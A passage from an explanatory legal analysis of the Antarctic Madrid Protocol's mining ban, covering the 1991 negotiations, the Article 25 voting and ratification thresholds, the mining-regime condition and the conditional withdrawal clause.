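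The other governments had a compromise ready before the June session ended. An American official said on 20 June that the United States would probably reject it, according to *U.S. Unlikely to Agree to Antarctic Mining Ban*, a Reuters report in the Los Angeles Times. Sorensen described the compromise as a clause that would let any single nation withdraw after 50 years and start mining. She wrote that the other 25 Consultative Parties found this unacceptable but agreed to it to keep the United States in the Antarctic Treaty.

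The United States still would not sign. Bohlen said that "we simply needed more time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Blocks Treaty to Protect Antarctica*, and the signing ceremony planned for the anniversary did not take place. The newspaper called the proposal a 55-year ban, although other accounts gave 50. The extra five years may reflect a withdrawal clause in the compromise like the one in the final Article 25. Under that article, a state may have to wait three years for an adopted change to enter into force before it can give two years' notice of withdrawal, which adds five years to the 50 before a review conference.

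Hawke wrote to Bush in protest, and on 3 July Bush announced that the United States would sign. In the statement, published by the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he accepted "the alternative to our proposal offered in Madrid" for lifting or amending the ban. He said it protected Antarctica "without foreclosing the options of future generations". His wording supports the order of events in the newspaper reports, in which the United States made a proposal, the others answered with an alternative in Madrid, and Bush accepted it after the session ended. On 24 July Garel-Jones told Parliament, in a written answer in Hansard (1991), that the way was clear for a final session.

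The review article became Article 25 in the Protocol that the parties adopted on 4 October. Any change made through a review conference still needs ratification by all 26 of the 1991 Consultative Parties, so the United States did not get rid of the veto. It obtained conditional withdrawal instead, which lets a state leave if an adopted change has not entered into force within three years. This is narrower than the walk-out clause Sorensen described, because a state cannot use it until a review conference has adopted a change to the ban. It is also much narrower than the free exit the United States first proposed.

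Neither Sorensen nor Garel-Jones gave the wording of the April draft. The concession on withdrawal is well supported, but their accounts do not show whether, between April and October, the negotiators also changed the majorities needed to lift the ban.

### The restraint from 1991 to 1998

The Final Act of 1991 kept "current constraints" on mineral activity in place until the Protocol entered into force, but it did not list them. The obvious candidates are the 1977 recommendation and the wider request of 1988.

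In 1988, delegates had asked for restraint until the Minerals Convention entered into force, but the Convention now had no prospect of doing so. The 1991 agreement instead kept the restraint in place until the Protocol took effect.

Until the Protocol took effect in January 1998, Antarctic minerals remained internationally under the kind of voluntary restraint that governments had first requested in 1977. The Final Act did not make this restraint a treaty obligation. It encouraged states to apply the Protocol's first four annexes early, as far as practicable, but these cover subjects such as waste and marine pollution, and the mining ban is in the main text. A government could still make the restraint binding on its own companies, as Congress had already done in the United States.

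## Whose votes and ratifications are needed to lift the ban?

Article 25 of the Protocol provides two ways to change the mining ban. The Consultative Parties can amend the Protocol at any time if all of them agree. From 14 January 2048, any one of them can also request a review conference, which can adopt a change by majority vote. Either way, a single government can stop the change by not ratifying it. Even if the vote succeeds, the ban continues unless a binding mining regime is in force.

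### Amendment by unanimous agreement

In the text published by the Centre for International Law, Article 25(1) allows amendment "at any time" under the procedure in Article XII(1)(a) and (b) of the Antarctic Treaty. All 29 Consultative Parties (the 26 from 1991 plus Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine) must therefore agree to an amendment and then ratify it.

If all 29 Consultative Parties wanted to allow mining next year, they would not have to wait until 2048 under Article 25(1). When President George H.W. Bush sent the Protocol to the US Senate, he wrote that for at least 50 years the ban could not be amended "by less than unanimous agreement" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1992).

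Each new Consultative Party gains a veto over this kind of amendment. If the parties had admitted Canada in Hiroshima, the number of governments that had to agree would have risen to 30.

States that have joined the Protocol but are not Consultative Parties, such as Greece, have no vote on a unanimous amendment. Under Article XII(1)(b) of the Treaty, they count as having withdrawn if they do not ratify the amendment within two years of its entry into force among the Consultative Parties. This rule was written in 1959 for the Treaty, so applying it to the Protocol takes some interpretation, but presumably a state that did not ratify would leave the Protocol and stay in the Treaty. Faced with an amendment lifting the ban, Greece would have to accept mining or leave an agreement that also covers waste, wildlife and marine pollution.

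Governments can change some other Antarctic rules more easily. The annual meeting can amend Annex I to the Protocol, which covers environmental impact assessment, by adopting a measure. The measure normally takes effect a year later, unless a Consultative Party asks for more time or states that it cannot approve it. The meeting cannot amend the mining ban this way because the ban is in the Protocol's main text.

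### Calling a review conference

Once the 50 years in Article 25(2) are over, any Consultative Party can request a review conference by writing to the US government. The conference must take place "as soon as practicable". The other parties cannot vote the request down, but the article sets no deadline, so they might drag out the preparations.

Bulgaria could request a conference, but Canada could not unless it had become a Consultative Party by then. A conference is held only on request, and the right to request one does not lapse, so the first might meet in 2048, in 2090 or never.

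The conference would review how the whole Protocol operates, and it could end without proposing any change to the ban.

### Twenty of the 26, and a majority of everyone

Under Article 25(3), adopting a change at the conference requires a majority of "the Parties", including three-quarters of the states that were Consultative Parties when the Protocol was adopted.

The Parties are all the states that have joined the Protocol, including those without a vote at the annual meeting. Wikipedia's article *Antarctic Environmental Protocol* gives 42 Parties as of 2022, with 29 Consultative Parties and 13 others. A majority is therefore 22, though it may be slightly higher if more states have joined since.

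At least 20 of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 have to vote in favour, because three-quarters of 26 is 19.5. A change also needs a majority of all 42 Parties, which is 22. The smallest coalition that could adopt one is therefore 20 of the 1991 states plus any two other Parties. If only 19 of the 1991 states supported mining, the proposal would fail even with the votes of all 16 other Parties, which would bring its total to 35 out of 42.

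Unlike the Minerals Convention's rule for its Commission, the article does not limit the count to states that are present and voting. On a plain reading, abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no, so seven of the 26 states could block adoption by not attending.

The seven claimant states are all among the 26. Together they could prevent the adoption of any change, but only if none of them supported it. If the Protocol had required two-thirds of the 26 instead of three-quarters, 18 votes would have been enough, and the claimants would have been two states short of a blocking group. The negotiators may have chosen three-quarters to let the claimants block a change, but the match could be a coincidence, since three-quarters was already the ordinary majority in the Minerals Convention's Commission.

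### All 26 must ratify

An adopted change enters into force under Article 25(4) once three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties have ratified it, including all 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991. There are now 29 Consultative Parties, so at least 22 must ratify. Ratification by all 26 of the 1991 states already meets that threshold, so the three-quarters test adds no further requirement.

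The three-quarters requirement would start to matter if there were 35 Consultative Parties, because three-quarters of 35 is 26.25 and a twenty-seventh ratification would be necessary. Ferrada reports that the next annual meeting will consider requests for consultative status from Belarus, Canada, Colombia and Türkiye. Admitting all four would bring the total to only 33. Even with 35, the nine states admitted since 1991 would have little power, since any one of them could supply the missing ratification.

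The decisive requirement is that all 26 states ratify. If one of them does not, the ban stays in force, even if the other 25 and every other Party to the Protocol ratify. That state does not have to vote against anything or give a reason. Article 25(4) also sets no deadline for ratifying, so the adopted text could take decades to enter into force.

A country's legislature can block ratification even if its government voted for the change at the conference. In the United States, ratifying a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting. If a president submitted a change to the ban as a treaty and all 100 senators voted, 34 could keep the ban in force.

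Ratification can also be slow when nobody objects. All 26 states had signed the Protocol within a year of its adoption, but the United Nations' registration record shows that the first ratification, Spain's, came on 1 July 1992, and that only ten states had ratified by October 1994, three years after adoption. South Korea became the twentieth in January 1996. If three-quarters of the 26 had been enough, the Protocol could have entered into force that February. Because all 26 were needed, it took almost two more years, until Belgium, India, Finland, the United States, Russia and Japan had also ratified. Bush had asked the Senate for "early and favorable consideration" in February 1992, but the United States did not ratify until April 1997.

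### What changes in 2048

The review conference adds to the existing procedure, so after January 2048 the Consultative Parties could still amend the Protocol unanimously without holding one. The table uses the 29 Consultative Parties as of 2026 and the 42 Protocol Parties as of 2022.

| | Unanimous amendment | Review conference |
|---|---|---|
| When it is available | At any time | From 14 January 2048, if a Consultative Party requests it |
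| Votes needed for adoption | All 29 Consultative Parties | 22 of the 42 Parties, including 20 of the 26 |
| Smallest group that can block adoption | 1 of the 29 | 7 of the 26 |
| Ratifications needed for entry into force | All 29 Consultative Parties | All 26 of the 1991 Consultative Parties |
| Smallest group that can block entry into force | 1 of the 29 | 1 of the 26 |

Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine lose the most under the conference procedure. Each can now veto an amendment that requires unanimity, but at a conference each would have one vote out of 42, and a change could enter into force without its ratification. Any state that later becomes a Consultative Party will be in the same position. Parties without consultative status, such as Greece and Canada, would be able to vote on the mining ban for the first time.

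The change is smaller for a country such as Australia, which is one of the 26. It can no longer block a text's adoption on its own, but it can still stop the text from entering into force. A government that wants to mine in 2048 will therefore find it easier to get a conference and a vote than to get the ban lifted.

A single opponent among the 26 can keep the ban in force by refusing to ratify, but it cannot make the other states stay in the Protocol. The conference vote still matters because adoption can give states a conditional right to withdraw. To prevent that right from arising, opponents have to block adoption, which takes seven of the 26 (or a large enough share of the wider membership).

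### The supposed expiry in 2048

The ban continues after 2048 if nobody requests a conference, if a conference proposes no change, if a proposal falls short of either majority, or if any of the 26 does not ratify. The most common mistake about the ban is that it ends in 2048. CleanTechnica's *Antarctic Treaty Protocol On Environmental Protection Bans Fossil Fuel & Mineral Exploitation* (2018), for example, reported that the Protocol had banned mining and fossil fuel development "until 2048".

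The mistaken belief that the Protocol expires in 2048 is common enough that the Consultative Parties adopted a resolution at their 2016 meeting in Santiago noting that it does not. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) reports that the meeting considered the misconception widespread. The article also corrects the related belief that a review will happen automatically. In one place, it gives the year the Protocol entered into force as 1988 instead of 1998, which would move the earliest review to 2038.

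The mining ban and the 2048 date are in the Protocol, not the Antarctic Treaty. The Treaty does not mention minerals, and its own review clause, Article XII(2), has allowed any Consultative Party to request a conference since June 1991. Some reports confuse the two agreements. *Valuable minerals under Antarctica's melting ice could mean a drilling-ban reversal*, in The Week, says that the Treaty bans commercial mining and that countries will be able to request changes to it from 2048.

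Calling the ban "permanent" is also misleading if it suggests that nobody can lift it. The United States agreed only to an "indefinite" ban, according to a 1992 House of Representatives committee statement quoted in Daily Maverick's *Antarctica Day 2024* (2024).

From 2048, a review conference can adopt a change to the ban by majority vote, but the change cannot enter into force unless all 26 of the 1991 states ratify it. Daily Maverick attributes to some prominent commentators the claim that the ban can then be lifted only by consensus and with an agreement to regulate mining. It calls this a "dangerous half-truth" because of the majority vote rule. But the commentators are closer to the truth about the final result, and saying that the ban can be lifted by majority vote would be at least as misleading.

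### Summaries that get the majorities wrong

Several organisations correctly reject the expiry claim but misstate the votes required. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* gives both adoption requirements correctly, as a majority of all Parties and three-quarters of the 1991 Consultative Parties. For entry into force, it mentions those 26 Consultative Parties but omits the requirement that three-quarters of current Consultative Parties ratify. The omission makes no practical difference while there are fewer than 35 current Consultative Parties.

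The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* says adoption needs a majority of all Consultative Parties, but Article 25(3) requires a majority of the Parties. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition, an environmental group, makes the same mistake on its page about the Protocol. Their reading would deprive the 13 other Parties of their votes. It would also make the majority requirement redundant for now, because 15 votes are a majority of the 29 Consultative Parties and any proposal that passes the other test already has 20.

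In a blog post, *The Antarctic Treaty – What Happens in 2048?*, the Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition (2024) gives yet another figure, a three-quarters majority of the Consultative Parties. Under that rule, a change would need the support of 22 of the 29, and eight could block it. The seven claimant states, which can block adoption on their own under the actual rule, would be one short.

A change can be adopted even if six of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991 vote against it. El Espectador's *El último territorio sin dueño* wrongly merges adoption and ratification into one step, saying that any amendment would need three-quarters of the Parties, including all 26. This is the most consequential of the errors. If adoption required all 26, New Zealand, for example, could block any change by itself, and the right to withdraw could not arise unless New Zealand had first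 voted for the change.

### Who counts as a Party?

The Protocol's text counts against the Australian reading, though that reading is understandable because the Consultative Parties alone make most Antarctic decisions. The preamble defines "the Parties" as the states that are parties to the Protocol, and Article 1 defines the Consultative Parties separately. Article 25 uses both terms. A Consultative Party can request a conference under paragraph 2, the Parties vote under paragraph 3, and the Consultative Parties ratify under paragraph 4. The drafters are unlikely to have switched terms twice in three paragraphs by accident.

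It is less clear whether the majority is of all the Parties or only of those that attend. Article XII(2) of the Antarctic Treaty, which covers conferences to review the Treaty, counts a majority of the parties "there represented". The Madrid negotiators borrowed from that article for unanimous amendments but left those two words out. This suggests that they meant all the Parties, although the Parties at a poorly attended conference might read the rule differently.

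This makes little difference at the moment, because 20 of the 1991 states need only two more votes for a majority of the 42 Parties. It would matter more if more states joined the Protocol. If all 58 parties to the Antarctic Treaty joined, a majority would be 30, and the 20 would need ten more votes. Once the Protocol had 52 Parties, even all 26 of the 1991 states would not be a majority.

If states disagreed about whether a proposal had enough votes or ratifications, the dispute could be hard to resolve. The Protocol's compulsory procedure for settling disputes covers the mining ban in Article 7 but not the amendment rules in Article 25. The states would have to consult each other, but none could insist on a binding ruling on that question alone. A tribunal might address the question indirectly if a company started mining and its government argued that the ban had ended. That dispute would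 fall under Article 7, and the tribunal would presumably have to decide whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met.

### If one of the 26 leaves

Article 25 does not explain what happens if one of the 1991 states has since lost its consultative status, left the Protocol or ceased to exist.

The last case has a precedent. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, less than three months after the Protocol's adoption, and the other parties accepted Russia's ratification in place of a Soviet one. Ukraine, another former Soviet republic, joined the Protocol separately in 2001 and is not one of the 26. If another of the 26 broke up, the state that continued its legal identity would probably keep the veto.

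Of the 26 states that were Consultative Parties in 1991, the 14 that were not original signatories of the Treaty could lose that status. If Ecuador, for example, closed its research programme and lost its vote at the annual meeting, Article 25(4) suggests that it would still have to ratify a change to the ban, because the article identifies the 26 by their status when the Protocol was adopted. But the article requires ratification by three-quarters of the current Consultative Parties "including" all those of 1991, and Ecuador could not be included in a group it no longer belonged to. The reading based on the literal wording about 1991 seems stronger, but a government that wanted to mine soon could argue that Ecuador's ratification was not needed.

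A state that had left the Protocol would cause more trouble. If its ratification were still required, the remaining Parties could change the ban through a conference only if a country no longer bound by the ban agreed. That country might already be mining and refuse in order to keep out competitors. The negotiators probably did not intend this, and the other Parties could argue that the requirement now covered only the 25 remaining states. But the text gives that argument little support, because it refers to all the states of 1991 and makes no exception for those that leave.

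Unanimous amendment might not get around the problem. Article 22(4) makes joining the Protocol a condition for becoming a Consultative Party, but it does not take consultative status away from a state that later leaves. If the United States left the Protocol but stayed in the Antarctic Treaty, it would keep its vote at the annual meeting and count towards the unanimity that Article XII(1) requires, even for amendments to the Protocol.

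### States that do not ratify a change

If all 26 of the 1991 states ratify a change that permits mining but Ukraine does not, the change enters into force. Article 25(4) does not say whether the change then binds Ukraine. The article has no equivalent of the two-year rule for unanimous amendments, under which a state that does not ratify eventually drops out.

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which contains the general rules on treaties, provides a default rule. Under its Article 40(4), an amendment does not bind a party that has not accepted it, and the old text still governs dealings between that party and the others. Ukraine could then argue that the other states were still bound by the mining ban in their dealings with Ukraine, even though they had lifted it among themselves. They would reply that Article 25(4) would be pointless if a state without a veto could hold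 them to the old rule. The Protocol's wording does not settle which argument is correct.

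## Why must a mining regime be in force before the ban ends?

Even with the required votes and ratifications, Article 25(5)(a) of the Protocol keeps the mining ban in place unless a treaty for deciding whether anyone may mine is also in force. This regime condition is only three sentences long in the text published by the Centre for International Law, but it leaves a good deal open to dispute.

### What the three sentences require

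The first sentence keeps the ban in place "unless there is in force a binding legal regime" on mineral activities. "Binding" excludes a code of conduct, or a voluntary restraint like the one that applied until 1998. "In force" excludes a treaty that governments have signed but not ratified, such as the Minerals Convention. It presumably also excludes provisional application, in which states agree to follow a treaty before it takes effect, so the ban would still bind a few governments that applied a mining treaty this way. *Environmental Emergencies in Antarctica* (2024), a German law article, explores provisional application for the Protocol's stalled annex on liability.

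The regime must also contain "an agreed means for determining whether, and if so, under which conditions" mining would be acceptable. This requires a procedure, but it sets no limit on environmental harm and does not require proof that mining has become safe, so even a regime with a lax test could satisfy it.

Under the second sentence, the regime must "fully safeguard the interests of all States" covered by Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. These include the claimants, the two states with a basis of claim, and the states that recognise no claims. Their interests conflict. New Zealand might insist on a reserved seat on any body that licenses drilling in its sector, while Japan might object that the seat favours a claim it rejects. Article 20(2) gives no tribunal the power to decide Article IV questions, so arbitrators hearing a dispute about a mine could check whether a regime was in force,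 but probably not whether it protected New Zealand's position.

The third sentence applies to review conferences. Any proposed change to Article 7 "shall include such a binding legal regime", so a conference cannot delete the ban and leave the rules for later. The sensible reading limits this requirement to proposals that would allow mining, because the sentence begins with "Therefore", which ties it to the lifting of the ban. Read literally, it would also apply to proposals to tighten the ban, and a government that wanted to narrow the exception for scientific research would absurdly have to attach mining rules to its proposal.

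### Ending the ban would not approve a mine

The words "whether, and if so" mean that mining can still be refused under the regime. If the regime worked like the Minerals Convention, any member of the Commission could keep every area closed indefinitely after the ban ended, so no company could drill for oil.

Ending the ban would still matter. The 1988 convention required only advance notice for prospecting, so under a similar regime survey ships could set out within months. A state can now keep all mining illegal by not ratifying a change, but once the ban ended it would have only the powers the regime gave it. If the regime approved mines by majority, other members could outvote that state.

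### Does the condition apply to a unanimous amendment?

According to the Australian Antarctic Program, the Consultative Parties could not remove the ban by either route unless a mining regime was in force and protected the interests covered by Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty. The wording of Article 25(5) of the Madrid Protocol supports this reading. Its first sentence says the ban continues unless a mining regime is in force, and it doesn't limit that condition to review conferences, which are mentioned only in the third sentence.

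However, the condition is itself part of the Protocol, so the 29 Consultative Parties could delete both the ban (Article 7) and the condition (Article 25(5)(a)) in a single unanimous amendment. In practice, a claimant that wanted a mining regime would refuse its consent until it got one.

A review conference might attempt something similar in two steps. It could first adopt an amendment removing the regime condition. Read literally, Article 25 would not require this amendment to include a regime, because it would not change Article 7. Once it was in force, a second amendment could remove the ban. Nothing in Article 25 expressly prevents this, though opponents would call it an evasion. Their main protection is that all 26 states would have to ratify both amendments.

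### How can an amendment include a regime that must already be in force?

The first and third sentences seem to contradict each other. If the regime must be in force before a conference can change Article 7, there is little point in including it in the change. If it exists only as part of the change, it cannot be in force before the change is.

The simplest solution is for the conference to adopt one amendment that contains the mining regime and ends the ban, with both taking effect on the day the amendment enters into force. This satisfies the first sentence, which requires the ban to last until there is a regime but doesn't require the regime to have existed for any length of time.

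The package could still take effect with important parts missing. If a new regime left its liability rules for later, as the 1988 Minerals Convention did, the ban would end before anyone had settled who pays for a spill. The regime would then need a rule like the Convention's, withholding permits until liability was settled.

Governments could instead bring a separate mining treaty into force first, and then amend Article 7 to incorporate it. This would give them time to set up its institutions and see whether they worked. But their parliaments would have to ratify a mining treaty while mining was still illegal.

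Because the ban continues "unless" a mining regime is in force, a government might argue that the ban ends automatically once a regime takes effect. A dozen states could then ratify a mining treaty and declare the ban over without a vote under Article 25. That reading is weak, because it would make the special majorities pointless, and a treaty among a dozen states would hardly safeguard the interests of all the others. Even so, the drafters of a separate mining treaty would be wise to include a clause keeping the ban in place until Article 7 is amended.

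### Does creating the regime require consensus?

The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty's *Final Report of the Forty-fifth Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2023) includes new wording about the mining ban for the Secretariat's website. The wording explains that a mining regime must be in force before the ban ends, then states that "the introduction of such a regime would require consensus." The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition agrees, and adds that the regime would need the ratifications Article 25(4) requires.

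The word "consensus" does not appear in Article 25, and Article 25(3) allows special majorities to adopt an amendment. If the amendment must include the regime, the same vote adopts both, so the regime does not seem to need consensus.

Other arguments support the Secretariat's position better than the article's wording does. The Consultative Parties adopted both the Minerals Convention and the Protocol by consensus, and they would probably negotiate a separate mining treaty the same way. The requirement to safeguard the interests of every state covered by Article IV also points towards consensus, since a conference could hardly claim to have met it if Argentina, for example, objected. The report also came from a meeting of the Consultative Parties, and under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement between the parties about what a treaty means counts when interpreting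 it. But a sentence drafted for a website is weak evidence of such an agreement, and the 13 Protocol Parties without consultative status had no vote at the meeting.

The Secretariat's sentence is therefore probably right about a regime negotiated separately at a consultative meeting, and probably wrong about one that a review conference adopts as part of an amendment. All 26 states would have to ratify the amendment in any case, but Bulgaria, Czechia and Ukraine could block a regime that needed consensus, and they could not block an amendment on their own. A consensus requirement would also reduce the leverage of governments that wanted to mine, because a single objector could stop the conference from adopting anything, and the right of conditional withdrawal arises only after adoption.

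### Would the Minerals Convention qualify?

A government that wanted a regime quickly would probably start with the 1988 *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Article 2 describes the convention as a means for "determining whether Antarctic mineral resource activities are acceptable". The wording of the regime condition is so similar that the negotiators in Madrid probably had the convention in mind. The convention would be binding once in force, and its permits would set the conditions for each mine.

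The convention might not meet this requirement for prospecting. The ban covers any activity relating to minerals, and the regime must include an "agreed means" of deciding whether "any such activities" are acceptable. Article 4 of the convention applied its environmental tests to prospecting too, but no international body had to approve a survey in advance. A strict reader could say that the "agreed means" for prospecting was only the sponsoring government's own judgment.

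The convention also covered a smaller area than the ban. Under Article 5 it applied to the continent, the islands, the ice shelves and the seabed out to the edge of the continental shelf. The Protocol's ban also covers the deep seabed south of 60° South. If governments revived the convention and deleted Article 7 entirely, that deep seabed would have neither a ban nor Antarctic mining rules. They would have to extend the convention to it or keep the ban there.

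The convention did about as much to settle the sovereignty question as a text can. Its preamble called for a regime acceptable to both claimants and non-claimants, and Article 9 provided that nothing done under the convention could support or weaken a claim. But at least four of the 26 states that must ratify a change to the ban became Consultative Parties too late to get an unconditional seat on the Commission. They would have good reason to ask for new terms before ratifying, and once states reopened one article, they would probably reopen others.

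### The liability annex as a guide to timing

The parties promised in Article 16 of the 1991 Protocol to write rules on liability for environmental damage. They did not adopt Annex VI, which covers only emergencies, until 2005. *Liability Annex*, a note on the British government's legislation website, explains that the annex requires operators to take preventive measures, make contingency plans and respond promptly to emergencies they cause. Operators that fail to respond become liable for the cost.

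The annex will enter into force once every state that was a Consultative Party in 2005 has approved it. *Negotiation, adoption and domestic implementation of the Annex on Liability* counted 19 of the 28 approvals needed in 2024. The annex was still not in force in September 2026, according to the Australian Antarctic Program, so the parties had no liability rules in force 35 years after first promising them. The latest approval listed in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Annex VI to the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* is Türkiye's, from October 2025, but it does not count towards the 28 because Türkiye has never been a Consultative Party.

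Even if the annex had needed approval from only three-quarters of the 28, or 21, it would have been two approvals short in 2024, so the requirement that all 28 approve does not by itself explain the delay. The same study suggests that governments were put off by the cost of responding to emergencies and by doubts that the annex was adequate, and that many gave Antarctic matters a low priority. Daily Maverick (2025) reported that many negotiators' home countries had not passed the necessary laws.

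A mining regime would be much harder to agree on than Annex VI. It would need its own liability rules and would have to settle who can license a mine and who receives the revenue, on land whose ownership is disputed. But some governments and companies would badly want it, whereas Annex VI offers its members costs and no income. When more was at stake, the Consultative Parties completed the Minerals Convention in six years of formal talks. The annex is better evidence that governments neglect Antarctic agreements they don't urgently need than that they can't finish them.

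The rules for mining the deep seabed elsewhere are a closer comparison, because there is commercial interest in mining there. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining beyond national waters, has not finished them either, even though its negotiators have no rival territorial claims to deal with. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025* (2025) described the draft as "heavily bracketed", meaning full of wording that was not yet agreed. Governments were still discussing inspection and how to tax seabed mines at a rate similar to that for mines on land. The International Seabed Authority's *Further Revised Consolidated Text* (2026), issued in June 2026, is the third revision of another draft.

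### The arguments for and against the condition

The best argument for the condition is that without it, each government could decide for itself whether to mine. If the parties deleted Article 7 and put nothing in its place, mining would fall under the Protocol's ordinary rules on environmental impact. Under Annex I, a government planning a mine would publish a draft assessment, allow 90 days for comments and give the annual meeting a chance to consider it. Waiting for the meeting could delay the decision by no more than 15 months. Other states could criticise the project but not refuse permission, and two governments could license rival companies to drill in the same place. A claimant that licensed a mine in its own sector would also reopen the sovereignty dispute.

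Requiring a mining regime to be in force first prevents a period in which mining is neither banned nor regulated. It also lets governments see the mining rules before they decide whether to end the ban.

The case against this condition is that the ban can outlast any reason for it. Even if all 26 states came to believe that mining could be done safely, the ban would continue until they had also agreed on licences, royalties, inspections and the treatment of claims. If those talks failed, the ban would remain even though no state still defended it. A state that opposed mining for commercial reasons could hide its motive by repeatedly objecting to the royalty terms. It could already block the change by not ratifying it, but the condition adds a long negotiation in which the change can fail without anyone vetoing it.

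A government that proposed drafting a mining regime today would look as if it was preparing to mine, so governments have little reason to start. But if talks begin only after someone finds a valuable deposit, governments will know who stands to gain from each rule, and agreement will be harder than it was in the 1980s.

Some critics think the condition makes mining too easy. Daily Maverick's *Helsinki Explained* objects that the Protocol provides for negotiating a mining agreement, "which is the opposite of a ban". It also reports that the Antarctic governance scholars Alan Hemmings and Patrick Flamm want a ban on oil and gas extraction that nobody could change. These are objections to having a review procedure at all. If governments kept the procedure and removed only the regime condition, the ban would be easier to lift.

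## Can a state leave if a vote to lift the ban is not ratified?

If a review conference votes for mining but another state refuses to ratify the change, a state that wants to mine can eventually leave the Protocol. Article 25(5)(b), in the text published by the Centre for International Law, says that if the change has not entered into force within three years, "any Party may at any time thereafter notify" the US government that it is withdrawing. The withdrawal takes effect two years later. The Protocol contains no other withdrawal clause, so a state cannot use this route before a conference has voted for mining.

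### The earliest exit is January 2053

The 50 years end on 14 January 2048. Suppose, unrealistically, that a state requested a conference and the conference adopted a mining amendment that same day. The three years would end in January 2051, and a state that gave notice at once would be out in January 2053. The last column of the table allows a year to convene the conference and six years to negotiate a mining regime, which is how long the formal talks on the Minerals Convention took.

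| Step | Earliest possible date | With seven years to convene and negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| A state requests a conference | January 2048 | January 2048 |
| The conference adopts a change to the ban | January 2048 | January 2055 |
| Three years pass and a state gives notice | January 2051 | January 2058 |
| The state leaves the Protocol | January 2053 | January 2060 |

Daily Maverick's *Cold rush* (2025) refers to "a withdrawal clause from January 2048", but the earliest a state could leave is five years later. The article also suggests that the United States could start the process now, but it could do so only under the Antarctic Treaty's separate exit rule.

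Three years is a short time for 26 ratifications, since the Protocol's own ratifications took more than six years. At that pace, states would gain the right to leave even if nobody opposed the mining amendment.

### Which failures open the exit, and for whom

The withdrawal clause applies to "any such modification or amendment", meaning a change to Article 7 proposed at a review conference. If a conference adopted new inspection rules that were not ratified, no state could leave under the clause. States also could not use it if the Consultative Parties agreed unanimously, without a conference, to lift the ban and then failed to ratify the amendment.

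It is less clear whether a state could leave over an unratified amendment that tightened the ban. The sentence before the clause requires a change to Article 7 to include a mining regime, so "such" an amendment most naturally means one that would permit mining. But a government that wanted to leave could argue that any adopted change to Article 7 counts. Conservationists who used a conference to narrow the exception for scientific research would then risk giving every Party a right to leave if one of the 26 failed to ratify.

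The words "at any time thereafter" mean the right has no expiry date. Read literally, the right would survive even if the last ratification arrived in the fourth year and the amendment entered into force. One missed deadline would then permanently turn the Protocol into a treaty that any Party could leave on two years' notice, which is what the United States had asked for in June 1991. On a narrower reading, the right exists to help states blocked by a refusal to ratify and ends once they are no longer blocked, but the text does not include that limit.

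Every Party gets the right to leave, however it voted. If New Zealand alone refuses to ratify, Japan can leave, but so can Greece, and so can New Zealand itself. Once a conference has adopted a mining amendment, any of the 26 states can therefore gain the right to leave by not ratifying it. The United States, for example, could vote for the amendment, fail to ratify it because 34 senators objected, give notice three years after its adoption because it had not entered into force, and be out two years later. A vote for a text does not oblige a government to ratify it, though the other Parties might complain that the United States was benefiting from its own inaction.

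### Bargaining after an adopted change

In the example of the Japanese oil company that wants to drill in the Ross Sea, a conference might adopt a mining amendment over New Zealand's opposition. New Zealand could then hold everyone to the ban for three years by not ratifying the amendment. After that, it could still stop the amendment from entering into force, but it could not keep Japan in the Protocol. If Japan left, New Zealand could face drilling without the environmental tests, liability rules and reserved seats that the amendment might have provided.

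Whether New Zealand gives in and ratifies depends on how likely it thinks Japan is to leave. Suppose it values the ban at 100, mining under the agreed regime at 40 and unregulated mining at 0 (the numbers are invented). Ratifying gives it 40. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that Japan will leave and mine, refusing has an expected value of 70, so it should refuse. At a 70% chance, refusing is worth only 30, so it should ratify. The two choices are equal at 60%.

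Japan can therefore press New Zealand to ratify by making its threat to leave more believable or by improving the offer. Stricter environmental rules or a share of the revenue might raise the value of regulated mining to New Zealand from 40 to 60. Ratifying would then be as good as refusing if the chance of Japan leaving were 40%.

The two years' notice leaves time for a deal. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. Japan could give notice, then revoke it if New Zealand ratified within the two years.

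Because of the clause, a government that opposes mining also has to act earlier. Its safe course is to vote against adoption at the conference and persuade six others of the 26 to do the same. Without the clause, it could let an amendment pass and rely on its parliament not to ratify it.

Governments that want to mine have a reason to promise too much. They need 20 of the 26 votes, and they can offer strict safeguards and generous royalties to get them, because the terms bind nobody until all 26 have ratified. A cynical government could help adopt an excellent mining regime, refuse to ratify it, and then mine outside it. Other governments should anticipate this, and they might not trust the promises of a state planning to leave.

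### Leaving without a vote

Before a conference adopts a change, a government that wanted to leave would have to rely on the general law of treaties. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal with the consent of all the parties. Under Article 56, a state can leave a treaty that has no provision on termination or withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the state must give 12 months' notice.

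Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives little help, because it covers treaties with no withdrawal clause and the Protocol has one. By granting a right to leave in one situation, the negotiators implied that there was none in others. The negotiating history supports this reading, since the United States proposed an exit on two years' notice and accepted a much narrower one.

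A government might instead argue that a mineral shortage had changed the circumstances so fundamentally that the Protocol no longer bound it. Article 62 of the Vienna Convention allows this only if, among other strict conditions, the parties did not foresee the change. The parties did foresee a shortage. According to the 1992 House of Representatives committee statement quoted by Daily Maverick, the United States refused a permanent ban because it might one day need Antarctic minerals.

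The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, though governments treat many of its rules as customary law. If a state announced an early withdrawal and started drilling, another Party could bring a case over the breach of Article 7. The tribunal would probably have to decide whether the withdrawal was valid, but the state might not obey the ruling.

### What a state could do after leaving

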